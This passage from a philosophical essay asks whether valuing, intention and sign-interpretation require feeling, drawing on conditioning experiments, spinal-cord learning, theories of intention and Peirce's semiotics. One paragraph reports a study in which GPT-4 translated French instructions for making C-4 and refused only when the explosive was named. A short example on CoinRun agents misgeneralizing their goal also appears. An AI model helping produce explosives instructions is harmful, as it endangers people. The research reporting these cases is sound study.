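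Ezequiel Di Paolo, another philosopher in this tradition, argues in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005) that self-maintenance alone is not enough. It distinguishes only between existing and ceasing to exist, but a creature must also be able to do better or worse while it is alive. Di Paolo therefore adds that the organism must regulate itself, by registering that it is drifting towards the limits of what it can survive and acting to turn back.

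Barandiaran and Rama extend the account to behaviour. A habit shapes what an animal does, and acting on the habit strengthens it. They think a single habit resembles a parasite more than a subject. But an animal has a web of habits that depend on one another, and any act can help to sustain the web or damage it. This gives behaviour its own standards, alongside those of metabolism.

Self-maintenance identifies a beneficiary, which the chess program seems to lack. But self-maintenance can't be the only source of value, because the bee's sting can be well or badly aimed even though stinging kills the bee. Simple physical systems such as whirlpools also sustain themselves for a time, and excluding them requires something like Di Paolo's extra condition.

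Whether self-maintenance answers the objection depends on what "matters to" means. If it means that an outcome affects an organism's survival and the organism regulates itself accordingly, then food matters to a bacterium. If it means that the organism minds what happens, metabolism doesn't guarantee that anything matters to it. But the argument from learning requires only agents that treat some things as better than others, whether or not they mind what happens. An opponent has to explain why nothing could treat some things as better than others without minding.

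### The case that valuing is felt

In *The Hidden Spring* (2021), the neuropsychologist Mark Solms argues that feelings enable an animal to decide which of its needs to serve now, often in a situation for which it has no ready response. The animal can't add up needs such as air, water, warmth and safety into a single total, because no amount of sleep makes up for a lack of water. The pleasantness or unpleasantness of feelings registers whether things are going well or badly, and their different qualities keep the needs apart, so that thirst doesn't feel like fear. Most breathing, for example, is automatic and unfelt, but a person in a room filling with smoke feels the lack of air and has to work out what to do.

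Solms puts the source of feeling in the upper brainstem. Small injuries there can end consciousness, while children born with almost no cerebral cortex still laugh and get angry. On this view, feeling is older than thought, and an emotion that nobody feels is a contradiction.

Short's own account of how purposes evolved gives Solms some support. According to Short, pleasure and pain respond to a wide range of things that benefit or harm an animal, which lets it learn to seek or avoid things for which it has no instinct. The argument starts from this kind of learning. Short doesn't conclude that all such learning involves pleasure and pain, but a defender of premise 4 needs an example that doesn't.

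It is less clear that choosing between needs requires feeling. A simple controller could have one store of energy and one of water, give each need a weight that rises steeply as its store runs low, and always meet the need with the greater weight. It would keep its needs separate, so a full energy store would not make up for an empty water store, and it would set priorities between them. We can describe all of this without mentioning experience. Solms could reply that a system which did this flexibly enough, in situations it had never met, would feel something. Perhaps it would, but that needs further argument, because the fact that setting priorities is useful doesn't show that feeling is the only way to set them.

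In *Why Is Anything Conscious?*, Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica (2024) try to show that nothing could have all the functions of consciousness without the experience. They start from axioms that they take to hold in every conceivable environment.

Their formal model describes a body by the "statements" it can make true, where a statement is a set of conditions that can hold together. Adding conditions to a statement gives a "completion" of it, and a statement also counts as a completion of itself. Natural selection makes some completions fit and others unfit. A policy π is correct when

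*E*<sub>I</sub> ∩ *E*<sub>π</sub> = *O*

where *E*<sub>I</sub> contains all the completions of the inputs, *E*<sub>π</sub> all the completions of the policy, and *O* only the fit ones. Suppose a deer hears a noise and can either run or graze. The completions of the input are {noise}, {noise, run} and {noise, graze}. The completions of the policy "run" are {run} and {noise, run}. Only {noise, run} is on both lists. If that is also the only fit completion, "run" is a correct policy.

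Bennett and colleagues argue that value comes before classification, reversing the usual explanation. The deer is first attracted or repelled by its own bodily states, and it forms categories such as "predator" to track what causes them. They hold that, for the organism, policies differ only in quality. An organism that can also identify which changes it causes itself has what they call a first-order self, and they argue that there is something it is like to be such an organism. Human access consciousness requires this self and further abilities built on it, including modelling how others see one. On their account, a "zombie" that acts in every way like a person but has no experience is therefore impossible.

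The argument is weakest where it moves from attraction and repulsion to felt quality. In the model, being repelled by a state comes down to which behaviour is fit and which policy the body follows, so the equation would be just as true of a deer that ran without feeling anything. The conclusion follows if being repelled in this way is a feeling, in a creature that maintains itself. A reader who doubts that the two are the same can accept the mathematics and treat it as a description of valuing without feeling.

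So it would help to find a real case in which an organism, or part of one, learns what is good or bad for a purpose without feeling it. Psychologists have looked for such cases in people and in severed spinal cords.

### Learning from cues that people cannot see

In *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues (2008) asked people to gamble on symbols they couldn't see. An abstract symbol appeared for 33 or 50 milliseconds between two scrambled images that masked it. The participant then made either a safe response, which won nothing, or a risky one. The risky response won £1 after one symbol, lost £1 after another, and did neither after a third. Participants saw only the masks, so the experimenters told them to follow their intuition. Each of the three sessions had 120 trials and used new symbols.

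To check that the masks worked, the experimenters showed participants two masked symbols in succession and asked whether they noticed any difference. The 20 participants were right 48% of the time, no better than guessing. On the gambling task they won £7.50 on average, where guessing would have won nothing, and by the end they responded correctly on 63% of trials. When they later saw the symbols unmasked, participants preferred the ones that had won them money to the ones that had lost them money. A formula like the value learner's also matched activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain involved in reward.

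There was already reason for caution, because Pessiglione and colleagues had excluded two further people who could describe parts of the symbols, and these two had won unusually large amounts. This suggests that seeing even part of a symbol helps a lot in this task. Among the remaining 20, the correlation between visibility test scores and winnings was 0.26, which was not significant, but a sample of 20 is too small to rule out a real correlation of that size. In *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning* (2015), Mastropasqua and Turatto also found learning from unseen cues, but only when people were attending to the place where the cue appeared.

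Later attempts have mostly failed. *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans* (Skora, Yeomans and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments, neither of which found any learning. The first repeated the masking task in a form meant to be more sensitive. The second used continuous flash suppression, in which rapidly changing patterns shown to one eye keep a person from seeing a picture shown to the other. This let the cue, the action and the outcome overlap in time. The second experiment also replaced the money with a primary reward. *Feasibility of unconscious instrumental conditioning* (Skora, Livermore and colleagues, 2023) reports an attempt to replicate the 2008 experiment with its original design, under a plan registered in advance. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the outcome as a failure in its entry *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning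 Demonstrated in the Human Brain*.

The next experiment tested whether people can use a value without seeing the cue, once they have learned it in the ordinary way. In *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding*, Skora, Scott and Jocham (2024) had people learn over 70 trials which of two visible symbols to approach and which to avoid, then masked the same symbols. They scored performance by d′, which is zero when people respond to both symbols alike. It was 2.90 when the symbols were visible and −0.26, not reliably different from zero, when they were masked. The same people also tried to learn about another pair of symbols that were masked from the start. They scored 0.03, a result about 17 times more probable if they had learned nothing than if they had learned.

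That last comparison depends on how much learning one expects. Skora and colleagues had planned to use an expected d′ of 0.7, based on the 2008 result, but raised it to 1.79 after the replications failed. Expecting a larger effect makes it easier to count a null result as evidence of absence. However, they report that the verdict would be the same for any expected value from 0.32 upwards, including the original 0.7, though much weaker learning remains possible.

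Even habits seem to need a visible cue. In *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception*, Höhmann, Jocham and Skora (2025) gave people 400 training trials in which they took or declined symbols that stood for ice creams. The experimenters then changed which ice cream was worth points, so the trained response was still correct for some symbols but wrong for others. When the 75 people in the final sample could see the symbols, they were right on 86% of trials where they should still take the ice cream, but on only 54% where they should now take one they had learned to decline, because habit interfered. With masked symbols, the figures were 46% and 44%, showing no sign of habit or of pursuing the new goal.

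Skora is an author of every study that found these null results. Skora and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Reber and others that reached the same conclusion, but more work from other laboratories would help. For now, the 2008 finding is weak evidence for any claim.

The failures don't show that valuing must be felt, though. The masks hid only the cue. People consciously saw whether they had won or lost, and could be pleased or annoyed about it, so even a successful experiment would have shown only that people can connect a felt reward with an unseen symbol. Masking also weakens the signal that reaches the rest of the brain. In their 2024 paper, Skora and colleagues themselves suggest that a masked symbol may fail to activate the regions that store its value. If so, people may fail because too little information gets through, and the same weak signal may also be why they don't consciously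 see the symbol.

The heart-rate evidence has the same limitation. The heart normally slows more after a loss that reveals an error than after a win. *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning* (Skora, Livermore and colleagues, 2022) found this difference only when people had glimpsed the cue. People could see the losses in both cases, so the slowing seems to depend on whether a loss carries information about the choice, and it isn't a simple measure of how much people dislike losing.

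In a few experiments, people don't notice the reward itself. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, a review of research on pain and sentience in fish, describes former opioid addicts who pressed a lever for doses of morphine so small that they reported feeling nothing. It also describes people who squeezed a handle harder for a large sum of money than for a small one, even though a picture of the money had appeared too briefly for them to notice. The morphine case is closer to what premise 4 requires, because what kept people pressing was apparently unfelt. But these people had been told what to do and had not learned it from the reward, and a faint improvement in mood is easy to miss when you are asked whether you can feel a drug.

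### Spinal cords cut off from the brain

In people, some feeling is always going on in the background, which makes it hard to test whether judgements of value need feeling. A spinal cord severed from the brain avoids this problem, if it feels nothing. The biologist Adrian Horridge began this line of work in insects with *Learning of Leg Position by the Ventral Nerve Cord in Headless Insects* (1962), in which he gave headless cockroaches a shock whenever one leg dropped below a certain level. Each of these "master" animals was paired with a "yoked control", which received the same shocks at the same moments wherever its own leg was. The masters learned to keep the leg up.

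James Grau and colleagues later adapted the procedure to rats. *Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation* describes how they cut the rat's spinal cord in the upper back and later place the rat in a tube with its hind legs hanging down. When one leg extends, a wire taped to the paw touches salt water and completes a circuit. The master rat then gets a shock to a muscle that lifts the leg.

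During a session of about 30 minutes, the master rats hold the leg up for longer and longer. The yoked rats' legs jerk at every shock, but *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function* reports no increase in how long the legs stay up. Timing might explain the difference, because a master's shock always arrives when its leg is down and a jerk can lift it furthest. A second test helps address this by giving every rat a shock whenever its leg is extended. According to *Central nociceptive sensitization vs. spinal cord training*, the former masters then relearn the response faster than rats that have had no earlier shocks, while the former yoked rats fail to learn it at all. The yoked rats' impairment lasts for more than a day.

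The learning in Grau's rats is unusual because it must take place in the cord, since the part of the cord that learns has no contact with the brain. *Metaplasticity and behavior* contrasts this with earlier experiments in which intact animals earned food by making a spinal reflex stronger. The stronger reflex survived when experimenters later cut the cord, but the brain had connected the reflex with the food, and the cord only stored the result. *Two Inhibitory Neuronal Classes Govern Acquisition and Recall of Spinal Sensorimotor Adaptation* (2024), by Lavaud, Takeoka and colleagues, reports similar learning in mice with severed cords. The mice needed one class of inhibitory neurons to acquire the response and another to recall it.

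*Maladaptive spinal plasticity opposes spinal learning and recovery in spinal cord injury* counts the rats' learning as instrumental by the usual behavioural criteria, and describes them as keeping the leg up to reduce their exposure to shock. But *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function* reports that the start of the shock, not its end, reinforced the response, so the cord isn't simply repeating whatever brings relief. The shock might instead punish lowering the leg. The cord also has few alternatives, since the leg is either up or down and the shock itself lifts it. A critic can reasonably call this a reflex that shocks adjust.

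Still, the leg's later behaviour depends on how its position was related to the shock, and this is at least a minimal form of treating one position as worse than another. The cord does no more here than the value learner does. None of these experiments tests whether the cord would let the leg drop if the shock became harmless, as the outcome learner would.

We also can't be certain that the spinal cord feels nothing. People with complete spinal injuries report no sensation from below the injury, but those reports come from their brains. In the 1850s the physiologist Eduard Pflüger concluded from the well-aimed movements of decapitated frogs that the spinal cord has its own consciousness. Few people believe this now, and Solms can't easily use it to escape the problem, because he thinks feeling comes from the upper brainstem, and the cord in these cases is cut off from it.

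Solms could instead accept the result and say that the cord has one problem and one response, and so has no priorities to set. That seems a good reply, but he would have to give up the claim that all valuing is felt. He could still claim that a creature needs feelings to weigh competing needs in unfamiliar situations, which the spinal experiments don't test. A deer in a strange suburb does have to choose between food and safety, and nobody has shown that it makes the choice without feeling anything.

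The severed cord also makes it hard to say whom the shock is bad for. If it is bad for anyone, it is bad for the rat, but the learning happens in the cord without the rat's brain, and the cord has no life of its own to maintain.

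## From acting for a purpose to intending

According to premise 2, whatever acts for a purpose intends something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) separates three things "intends" could mean here: intending to do something in the future, doing one thing with the intention of doing another, and doing something intentionally. A person can intend to review a book before opening it. A creature that learns what works need not look ahead like that, so premise 2 is mainly about the intention with which it acts.

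Suppose a hungry rat usually runs straight down a corridor to a cup of food. It has also explored a side passage to the cup while the cup was empty, much as Tolman and Honzik's rats learned their maze before it contained any food. One day a gate blocks the corridor, and the rat turns back and takes the side passage. Whether the rat intends to reach the food depends on what an intention is, and philosophers disagree about that.

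### Four accounts of intention

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) begins with a special sense of the question "Why?", which asks for the agent's reason for acting. In her best-known example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* retells, a man is moving his arms up and down. Asked why, he says he is operating a pump. Asked why he is doing that, he says he is pumping water into a house. The water is poisoned, and he wants to kill the people who live there. Each answer describes something he is doing intentionally. If he replied that he hadn't realised he was pumping water, he would not be doing that intentionally. He also knows what he is doing without observing it, just as you know what you are writing on a board while everybody else has to look.

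Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, explains the difference with Anscombe's case of a shopper and a detective. The shopper carries a list of things to buy, and the detective follows and lists what goes into the basket. If either list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects the list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket.

The rat can't answer questions about its reasons, but Anscombe thought that animals act intentionally, even though only people can express an intention other than by acting on it. She would presumably grant the rat an intention, but a simpler one than the man's. Even people may not have to know that they are doing something to do it intentionally. The American philosopher Donald Davidson pointed out that someone pressing hard to make ten carbon copies may be making all ten intentionally without knowing whether the last one is legible.

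Davidson argued in 1963 that a person acts for a reason when a desire and a belief cause the action. Larry goes to the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. He may also want a cream soda and know that the barber sells it, but the soda isn't his reason unless wanting it made him go. The desire and belief must also cause the action in the right way. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope and knows that he could let go. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he didn't let go intentionally. Many philosophers therefore add that the desire must guide the movement while it is happening. The climber's desire didn't guide his hands, because nerves would have loosened his grip even if he had noticed that the rope was also clipped to his harness and that letting go would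 achieve nothing.

The rat seems to satisfy all this. It wants food, it has learned that the side passage leads to it, and its detour depends on both. The devaluation experiments show that rats can combine a want with information about how to satisfy it. Yet Davidson denied that animals act intentionally, because he thought that only a creature with the concept of belief can have beliefs, and that animals lack this concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that few philosophers still defend scepticism about animal agency. The rest of Davidson's account also doesn't seem to need his requirement, since the explanation of Larry's trip to the barber doesn't depend on Larry ever having thought about beliefs.

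The legal philosopher R. A. Duff defines intention similarly. He holds that people act with the intention of bringing about an outcome if they want it, believe that the act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) applies this to machines that learn as the value learner does, by storing a number for each action. If a designer rewards such a machine for an outcome, one can plausibly say that it desires the outcome, and training makes it choose the actions that led there. But the paper concedes that it may be a stretch to say the machine has beliefs, because it has no model from which it could know that the outcome is possible. This seems a serious problem for the value learner, but not for the outcome learner, whose prediction of a pellet is something like a belief.

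Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) sets a stricter standard for intention. Suppose you can take one holiday this year and find Poughkeepsie and Daytona Beach equally attractive. Once you intend to go to Daytona Beach, you stop deliberating, book a hotel there and turn down anything that would clash with the trip. A desire to go would not have these effects, since you could keep wanting both holidays equally. The intention must also resist reconsideration, because there is no point in booking a hotel if you expect to change your mind.

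The rat's detour doesn't show a commitment of this kind, because the rat may simply have chosen again when it met the gate. The case for commitment would be stronger if the rat picked one of two equally good passages, kept to it when it passed an opening to the other, and prepared for something it would meet at the far end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions an argument by Kaufmann that chimpanzees plan well enough to meet Bratman's conditions.

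Harry Frankfurt (1978) starts with much simpler creatures. When a spider walks across a table, it controls its own legs, and the movements have an aim for the spider. If a boy tied strings to the legs and pulled them in the same pattern, the legs would move but the spider would not be walking. In *Primitive agency and natural norms*, Burge (2009) also looks for agency in simple organisms, wherever the whole organism produces and coordinates the behaviour. Fermín Fulda argues that even bacteria can be agents, without having any cognition.

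The rat easily qualifies as an agent by these standards, but that doesn't show that it has an intention. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on action ranks the spider's purposeful activity below intentional action. Davidson defines action by intention, so Frankfurt's spider is a problem for him only if it acts without one. The lecture notes *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* question whether we can be sure that it does, and recommend a study of spider cognition.

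Hurley's *Making Sense of Animals* sets a more demanding standard that an animal could still meet. Hurley argues that an animal can have its own reasons for acting without having concepts for them. Its response depends on what it is after as well as what it perceives, so the same perception can lead to different responses. An animal can therefore make an error, try again, and try a different means to the same end. The rat at the gate does this when it gives up the corridor but keeps the food as its end. If it had just eaten its fill, it would presumably not have taken the side passage when it met the same gate.

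### Intended effects and foreseen ones

An agent doesn't intend everything it knowingly brings about. Suppose Anscombe's man is only paid to pump, finds out that the water is poisoned, and carries on for the money. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he poisons the household intentionally, although he neither wants nor intends to harm them. In many formal logics of intention, however, anyone who intends something also intends whatever it logically entails. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) explains that researchers have long considered this too strong, because people foresee necessary consequences of their actions without intending them.

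In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) propose that, roughly, an agent intended an outcome if it would no longer have preferred its act had that outcome been certain to happen anyway.

The exact definition is a little more complicated. Let *U*(*a*) be the expected value of act *a* for the agent. Let *U*(*b* | *S*) be the expected value of the best alternative *b* if the outcomes in the set *S* were going to turn out just as *a* would have made them. The agent intends to affect an outcome by doing *a* if the outcome belongs to some set *S* for which

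*U*(*a*) ≤ *U*(*b* | *S*)

and *S* contains nothing superfluous, which means that *U*(*a*) > *U*(*b* | *T*) for every set *T* that leaves out part of *S*.

Suppose the rat values food at 10 and the effort of the detour at −2. A loose board in the side passage always rattles. The rat has learned to expect the noise and mildly dislikes it, valuing it at −1. The detour is then worth 10 − 2 − 1 = 7.

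| What would happen anyway | Value of staying at the gate | Does the rat still prefer the detour, worth 7? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | Yes |
| The board rattles | −1 | Yes |
| The food arrives | 10 | No |
| Both | 9 | No |

So the rat intends to get the food and merely foresees the rattle. Securing both outcomes would also keep the rat at the gate, but securing the food alone is enough, so the set containing both has an unnecessary member. Without the condition on *T*, the rattle would count as intended too.

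The same condition works for agents with more than one reason to act. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch. Each death is worth 50 to him, and going to jail is worth −200. If we add that his chance of jail is one in ten, planting the bomb is worth 100 − 20 = 80. If either victim were going to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth only 50, so Louis would still plant the bomb. Considering each death separately would therefore suggest that he intended neither. If both were going to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth 100 and he would not plant the bomb, so he intended both deaths.

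The verdict also depends on which alternative the rat's choice is compared with. Suppose there is another passage to the food, quieter but longer, which takes 5 units of effort and so is worth 5. When the short passage is compared with this one, the food makes no difference to the choice, because both passages lead to it. The rat takes the short passage rather than the long one to save effort, and it takes the short passage rather than staying at the gate to get food. This seems right. As Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner point out, someone choosing between two jobs with equal pay doesn't choose either of them for the money.

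A drawback is that the verdict on what someone intends depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one person and stop. If the model treats the collision and the death as separate outcomes, whoever diverts the trolley intends the collision but not the death. If the model includes only the death, the same person intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using the coarser model for someone who can't imagine hitting a person without killing them. It is hard to know which outcomes a rat distinguishes, and therefore which model to use for it.

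Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test has another fault, which Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) correct in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. The test treats the best possible outcome as the intended one, even if the agent can't influence it. For example, a program that recommends videos to keep people watching might score highest when a viewer happens to fall asleep with the app running. By this test, the program intends only that outcome, which it can't influence. Ward and colleagues apply the test separately to each set of circumstances, so an agent can intend only what it believes it can affect.

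They also give a version that doesn't depend on knowing the agent's beliefs. The experimenter guarantees the outcome and observes whether the agent changes its behaviour. One of their examples is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin normally lies at the far right end of each level. A program trained only on such levels still ran to the end when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, so it had not been running there to get the coin. A program trained with coins in many different places stopped running to the end in that situation.

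Hammond's experiment with thirsty rats comes close to this behavioural test, and the rats passed it. But the value learner would pass too, so passing doesn't show that an animal predicts the outcome when it acts. Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural test agrees with the definition based on beliefs if the agent responds optimally to every change of this kind and never switches unless it has something to gain. Neither the value learner nor the outcome learner responds optimally, since both are slow to learn that pressing has become pointless.

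Securing an outcome can also give the agent new information. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken at face value, this means GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may instead not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive.

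### Whether an agent must be aware of its intention

None of the four accounts mentions experience. Davidson requires desires and beliefs with the right effects, Bratman identifies intentions by their role in planning, and Frankfurt's spider only has to control its legs. The formal test uses preferences, probabilities and alternatives. Searle could reply that nothing has beliefs or desires unless it is capable of conscious states. That objection would apply to unconscious aboutness of any kind, so it raises no special difficulty for intention.

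Anscombe's account comes closest to requiring consciousness, because her agents know what they are doing without observing it. But she puts this knowledge in the same class as our knowledge of where our limbs are. Such knowledge is available for speech and reasoning, which makes it access-conscious in Block's sense, but we would need a further argument to show that having it must feel like something. Anscombe requires this self-knowledge in full only of creatures that can talk.

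Even self-knowledge would be unnecessary if people could pursue a goal without knowing they had it. In *The Automated Will*, Bargh, Lee-Chai and colleagues (2001) reported five experiments in which people seemed to do this. In the first, 78 people solved a word-search puzzle. The hidden words included "win", "compete" and "succeed" for some people, and "ranch", "carpet" and "river" for the others. Everyone then searched for words in further puzzles. Those who had seen the achievement words found more, and Bargh and colleagues concluded that these words had activated a goal of performing well.

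Harris, Coburn and colleagues (2013), in *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*, repeated the experiment with 106 students and did not find the effect. Each student drew a sealed puzzle from a box, so the experimenter could not know who had received which words. After eight exclusions, the students with achievement words had found an average of 17.8 of the 30 hidden words, and the others had found 19.4. The difference was not significant, and it was in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.64 to 0.15 standard deviations, whereas well-known studies of goal priming had reported effects between 0.5 and 1. Bargh and colleagues had found a stronger effect after a five-minute delay, so Harris and colleagues also tried a delay, with 66 people, and again found no effect. They had to make new puzzles because most of the original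 materials no longer existed, but an effect that depended on the exact puzzles would not be much evidence for unconscious goals.

Psychologists still disagree about goal priming in general. *An updated meta-analysis of the primed goal-organizational behaviour relationship* puts the average effect of priming people to achieve at 0.44 standard deviations, across 43 results. But Shanks and Vadillo (2021), in *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming*, analysed 13 results from workplaces and similar settings and found signs that the studies were too small and that failures had gone unpublished. Averaging published results doesn't by itself correct for these problems. They also compared an earlier estimate of priming's effect in such settings, 0.68, with an estimate of 0.34 for setting people explicit goals. It would be surprising if priming people, for example with a photograph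 of a woman winning a race, were twice as effective as telling them what to aim for.

So these experiments are poor evidence that people pursue goals without knowing it. Even a reliable effect would do little to support premise 4, because the participants were conscious throughout. In Bargh's experiment, they could see the achievement words and knew that they were looking for words in the later puzzles. At most, they didn't know that they had become keener to do well, or why. That would count against a strict requirement of self-knowledge.

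### How much of premise 2 holds

In the thinnest sense, to intend an outcome is just to act purposefully for it. This makes Premise 2 true, but only by definition. The value learner then has intentions, and the severed spinal cord that learns to keep a leg up might have them too, unless we add Burge's condition that the behaviour must come from the whole organism.

A stronger sense of intending, close to Davidson's but without the concept of belief, requires each act to depend on what the agent predicts it will bring and how much the agent now wants that. The rerouted rat intends to reach the food in this sense if it takes the side passage because it expects food at the end. Adams's overtrained rats apparently did not intend to get pellets, although they had learned what works. Premise 2 is therefore false in this sense if it covers everything that learns what works. It can still hold for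 animals that pass the devaluation test, and the argument could continue with those animals alone.

A full human intention requires two further abilities. The agent must be able to settle on a course of action and let that decision limit its later choices, and it must ordinarily know what it is doing and why. Learning what works does not guarantee either ability. An animal could have both and still lack the communicative intentions that the philosopher Paul Grice used to explain speaker's meaning, because those also involve an audience.

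## When a response interprets something as a sign

Adams's overtrained rats apparently did not intend to get pellets, but they may have been treating the lever as a sign of pellets. If so, a creature can interpret things without intending anything in the stronger sense, and the argument may not need premise 2. That depends on what it takes to interpret something as a sign.

### Sign, object and interpretant

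Peirce thought that a sign always involves three things: the sign itself, the object it stands for, and an interpretant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a molehill on a lawn. The molehill is the sign, the mole is its object, and the interpretant is the gardener's conclusion that there are moles about. The interpretant could also be something the gardener does, such as setting a trap. Bergman's *C. S. Peirce on Interpretation and Collateral Experience* (2010) stresses that the interpretant is not the interpreter, who here is the gardener.

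Most features of the molehill, such as its colour and size, don't matter to its being a sign of moles. It is a sign of moles because moles make such mounds. Peirce called a sign with a real connection of this kind to its object an index. An icon, such as a portrait, stands for its object by resembling it, and a symbol, such as the word "mole", does so by convention or habit.

In the 1860s Peirce held that every interpretant is another sign, which needs its own interpretant, and so on without end. This makes it hard to see how any sign comes to have an object. Someone who knows no Finnish could follow a Finnish dictionary from word to word for years without finding out what any of the words are about. Bergman describes two later changes that let the process stop. Peirce came to accept feelings and actions as interpretants, and came to hold that an interpretation means something only if it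 could affect how we would act.

Both changes appear in drafts that Peirce wrote in 1907 for a magazine article on pragmatism. According to Schmidt (2022), in *Peirce's evolving interpretants*, the drafts run to more than 500 handwritten pages, and both *The Nation* and *The Atlantic Monthly* declined the article. In them Peirce distinguishes three kinds of interpretant:

- An emotional interpretant is a feeling, such as the one a piece of music conveys.
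- An energetic interpretant is an effort or action. When an officer shouts "Ground arms!", the soldiers interpret the command by slamming down the butts of their rifles.
- A logical interpretant is a thought or, at the end of a chain of thoughts, a habit.

Peirce added that the command works better the less thought comes between hearing it and acting on it. Short argues that some interpretations have to be like this, because if only a thought could interpret a thought, we would never get from thinking to acting.

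### Whether every sign produces a feeling

In the 1907 drafts, Peirce also says something awkward for premise 4. He claims that the interpretant includes feelings "in all cases", because there must at least be a sense of understanding the sign. Even the soldiers first take in the command through an emotional interpretant. If this applies to every creature, then on Peirce's theory nothing without feelings interprets anything.

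Peirce may not have meant it so broadly. In one draft, which Schmidt quotes, he says only that a sign must have an emotional meaning to be a sign "to us". Elsewhere he says this meaning is a quality of feeling, not the actual feeling the sign brings. He also says that habits, which he thought were the best interpretants of general concepts, may be entirely unconscious. But Peirce defined feelings as qualities of consciousness, so it isn't clear that a creature without consciousness could have even this quality of feeling.

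Peirce also divided interpretants into the immediate (how a sign is fit to be interpreted), the dynamic (how someone actually interprets it) and the final (roughly, the ideal interpretation), and scholars disagree about how the two divisions are related. James Liszka and Lalor (1997), in *The Classification of Peirce's Interpretants*, hold that the emotional, energetic and logical interpretants are the same three in a more specific form. Schmidt largely agrees, and concludes that every sign has an emotional interpretant because every sign has an immediate one. Short thinks the two divisions are independent, so a sign's immediate, dynamic and final interpretants could all be actions.

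If Short is right, Peirce's theory has room for interpretation without feeling. Liszka's reading, as Schmidt presents it, doesn't exclude it either, because it treats the emotional interpretant as the form that the immediate interpretant takes in human beings. Still, Peirce is a poor authority for premise 4. The drafts are unfinished, and *Pragmatism, logic, and manuscript R318* suggests that their definition of how signs work may not fit their account of interpretants. Short's definition of interpretation, which doesn't require a feeling, has to be judged on its merits.

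### Why interpretation has an end

In the same drafts, Peirce contrasts two ways in which one event can lead to another. In the mechanical way, A produces B and B produces C, but the fact that C is coming has no influence on whether A produces B. In the other way, B happens as a means to C. Peirce's example is a microscopist who wonders whether some intelligence, however low, guides the movements of a tiny animal. The test is whether the animal makes a movement when that movement is likely to lead to a certain result, and not otherwise. Hammond's experiment with thirsty rats, some seventy years later, was a test of this kind.

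Peirce thought that signs work in this second way, but he didn't make clear who or what is pursuing the end. The officer shouts the command in order to have it obeyed. The mercury in a thermometer is also a sign, but warm weather doesn't push it up so that people can read the temperature. Short concludes that the end always belongs to the interpreter. People and animals are already pursuing their own purposes, and they take things as signs when those things are connected to what they are pursuing.

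In one of Short's examples, Jones pokes Smith in the back, hoping to ask for a loan, and the poke makes Smith turn round more or less mechanically. Turning round is an effect of the poke, but it also interprets the poke, for three reasons. People have the capacity to react like this because it serves their purposes. Smith can suppress the reaction, as adults do when they are busy and a child keeps poking them. Smith also turns to see who or what did the poking and pays little attention to the poke itself.

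The end also helps determine what a sign stands for. Short says we should find a sign's object by looking at whatever determines whether the interpretation succeeds or fails.

### The definition and the bear

Short's main example is a bear that smells rotting wood and claws open a log to get at the grubs inside. The definition has three clauses. A response R interprets something, X, as a sign of an object, O, if and only if:

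(a) R is a response to X, or a feature of such a response, and is for some purpose, P.

(b) R is based on a relation between X and O, or between things of their types. The relation may be actual, past, apparent or supposed.

(c) O's being the case would help to make R suitable for P.

For the bear, X is the smell, R is the clawing, P is getting something good to eat, and O is the presence of grubs in the log.

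Clause (a) excludes mere effects. If the dust from the log makes the bear's eyes water, this may protect its eyes, but it isn't part of the bear's search for food. A response can be automatic, as long as the capacity for it exists for the sake of such responses and it occurs during purposeful behaviour, where the bear can correct it if it doesn't work.

Clause (b) excludes luck. A bear that finds grubs by chance while sharpening its claws on a log has not interpreted the smell. The clawing interprets the smell only if it depends on a connection between the smell and grubs, which the bear may have learned or its ancestors may have encountered over many generations.

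Clause (c) ties the object to the purpose. Rotting wood gets its smell largely from fungus, so the smell is more closely connected with fungus than with grubs. Fungus also helps the bear, since it softens the wood and so makes clawing more likely to succeed. Short would answer that the object is still the grubs, because the explanation of the response determines which kind of help counts. Bears came to claw such logs because there were grubs in them, and would not have done so for soft wood alone.

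The same explanation makes the object grubs rather than food in general. We can also truly say that the bear is after food, protein or a means of survival, but Short looks for the most specific description that the relation in clause (b) supports. If the habit had grown out of finding both grubs and beetles, the object would be grubs or beetles. If the bear can smell which grubs are good to eat, the object is only those grubs.

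The object is still somewhat vague. If an equally nourishing species of grub replaced the original one, nothing would change for the bear. Our word "grub" also implies knowledge of insects that the bear lacks, so even a correct description of the object can suggest that the bear understands more than it does.

### Purpose as a fourth element

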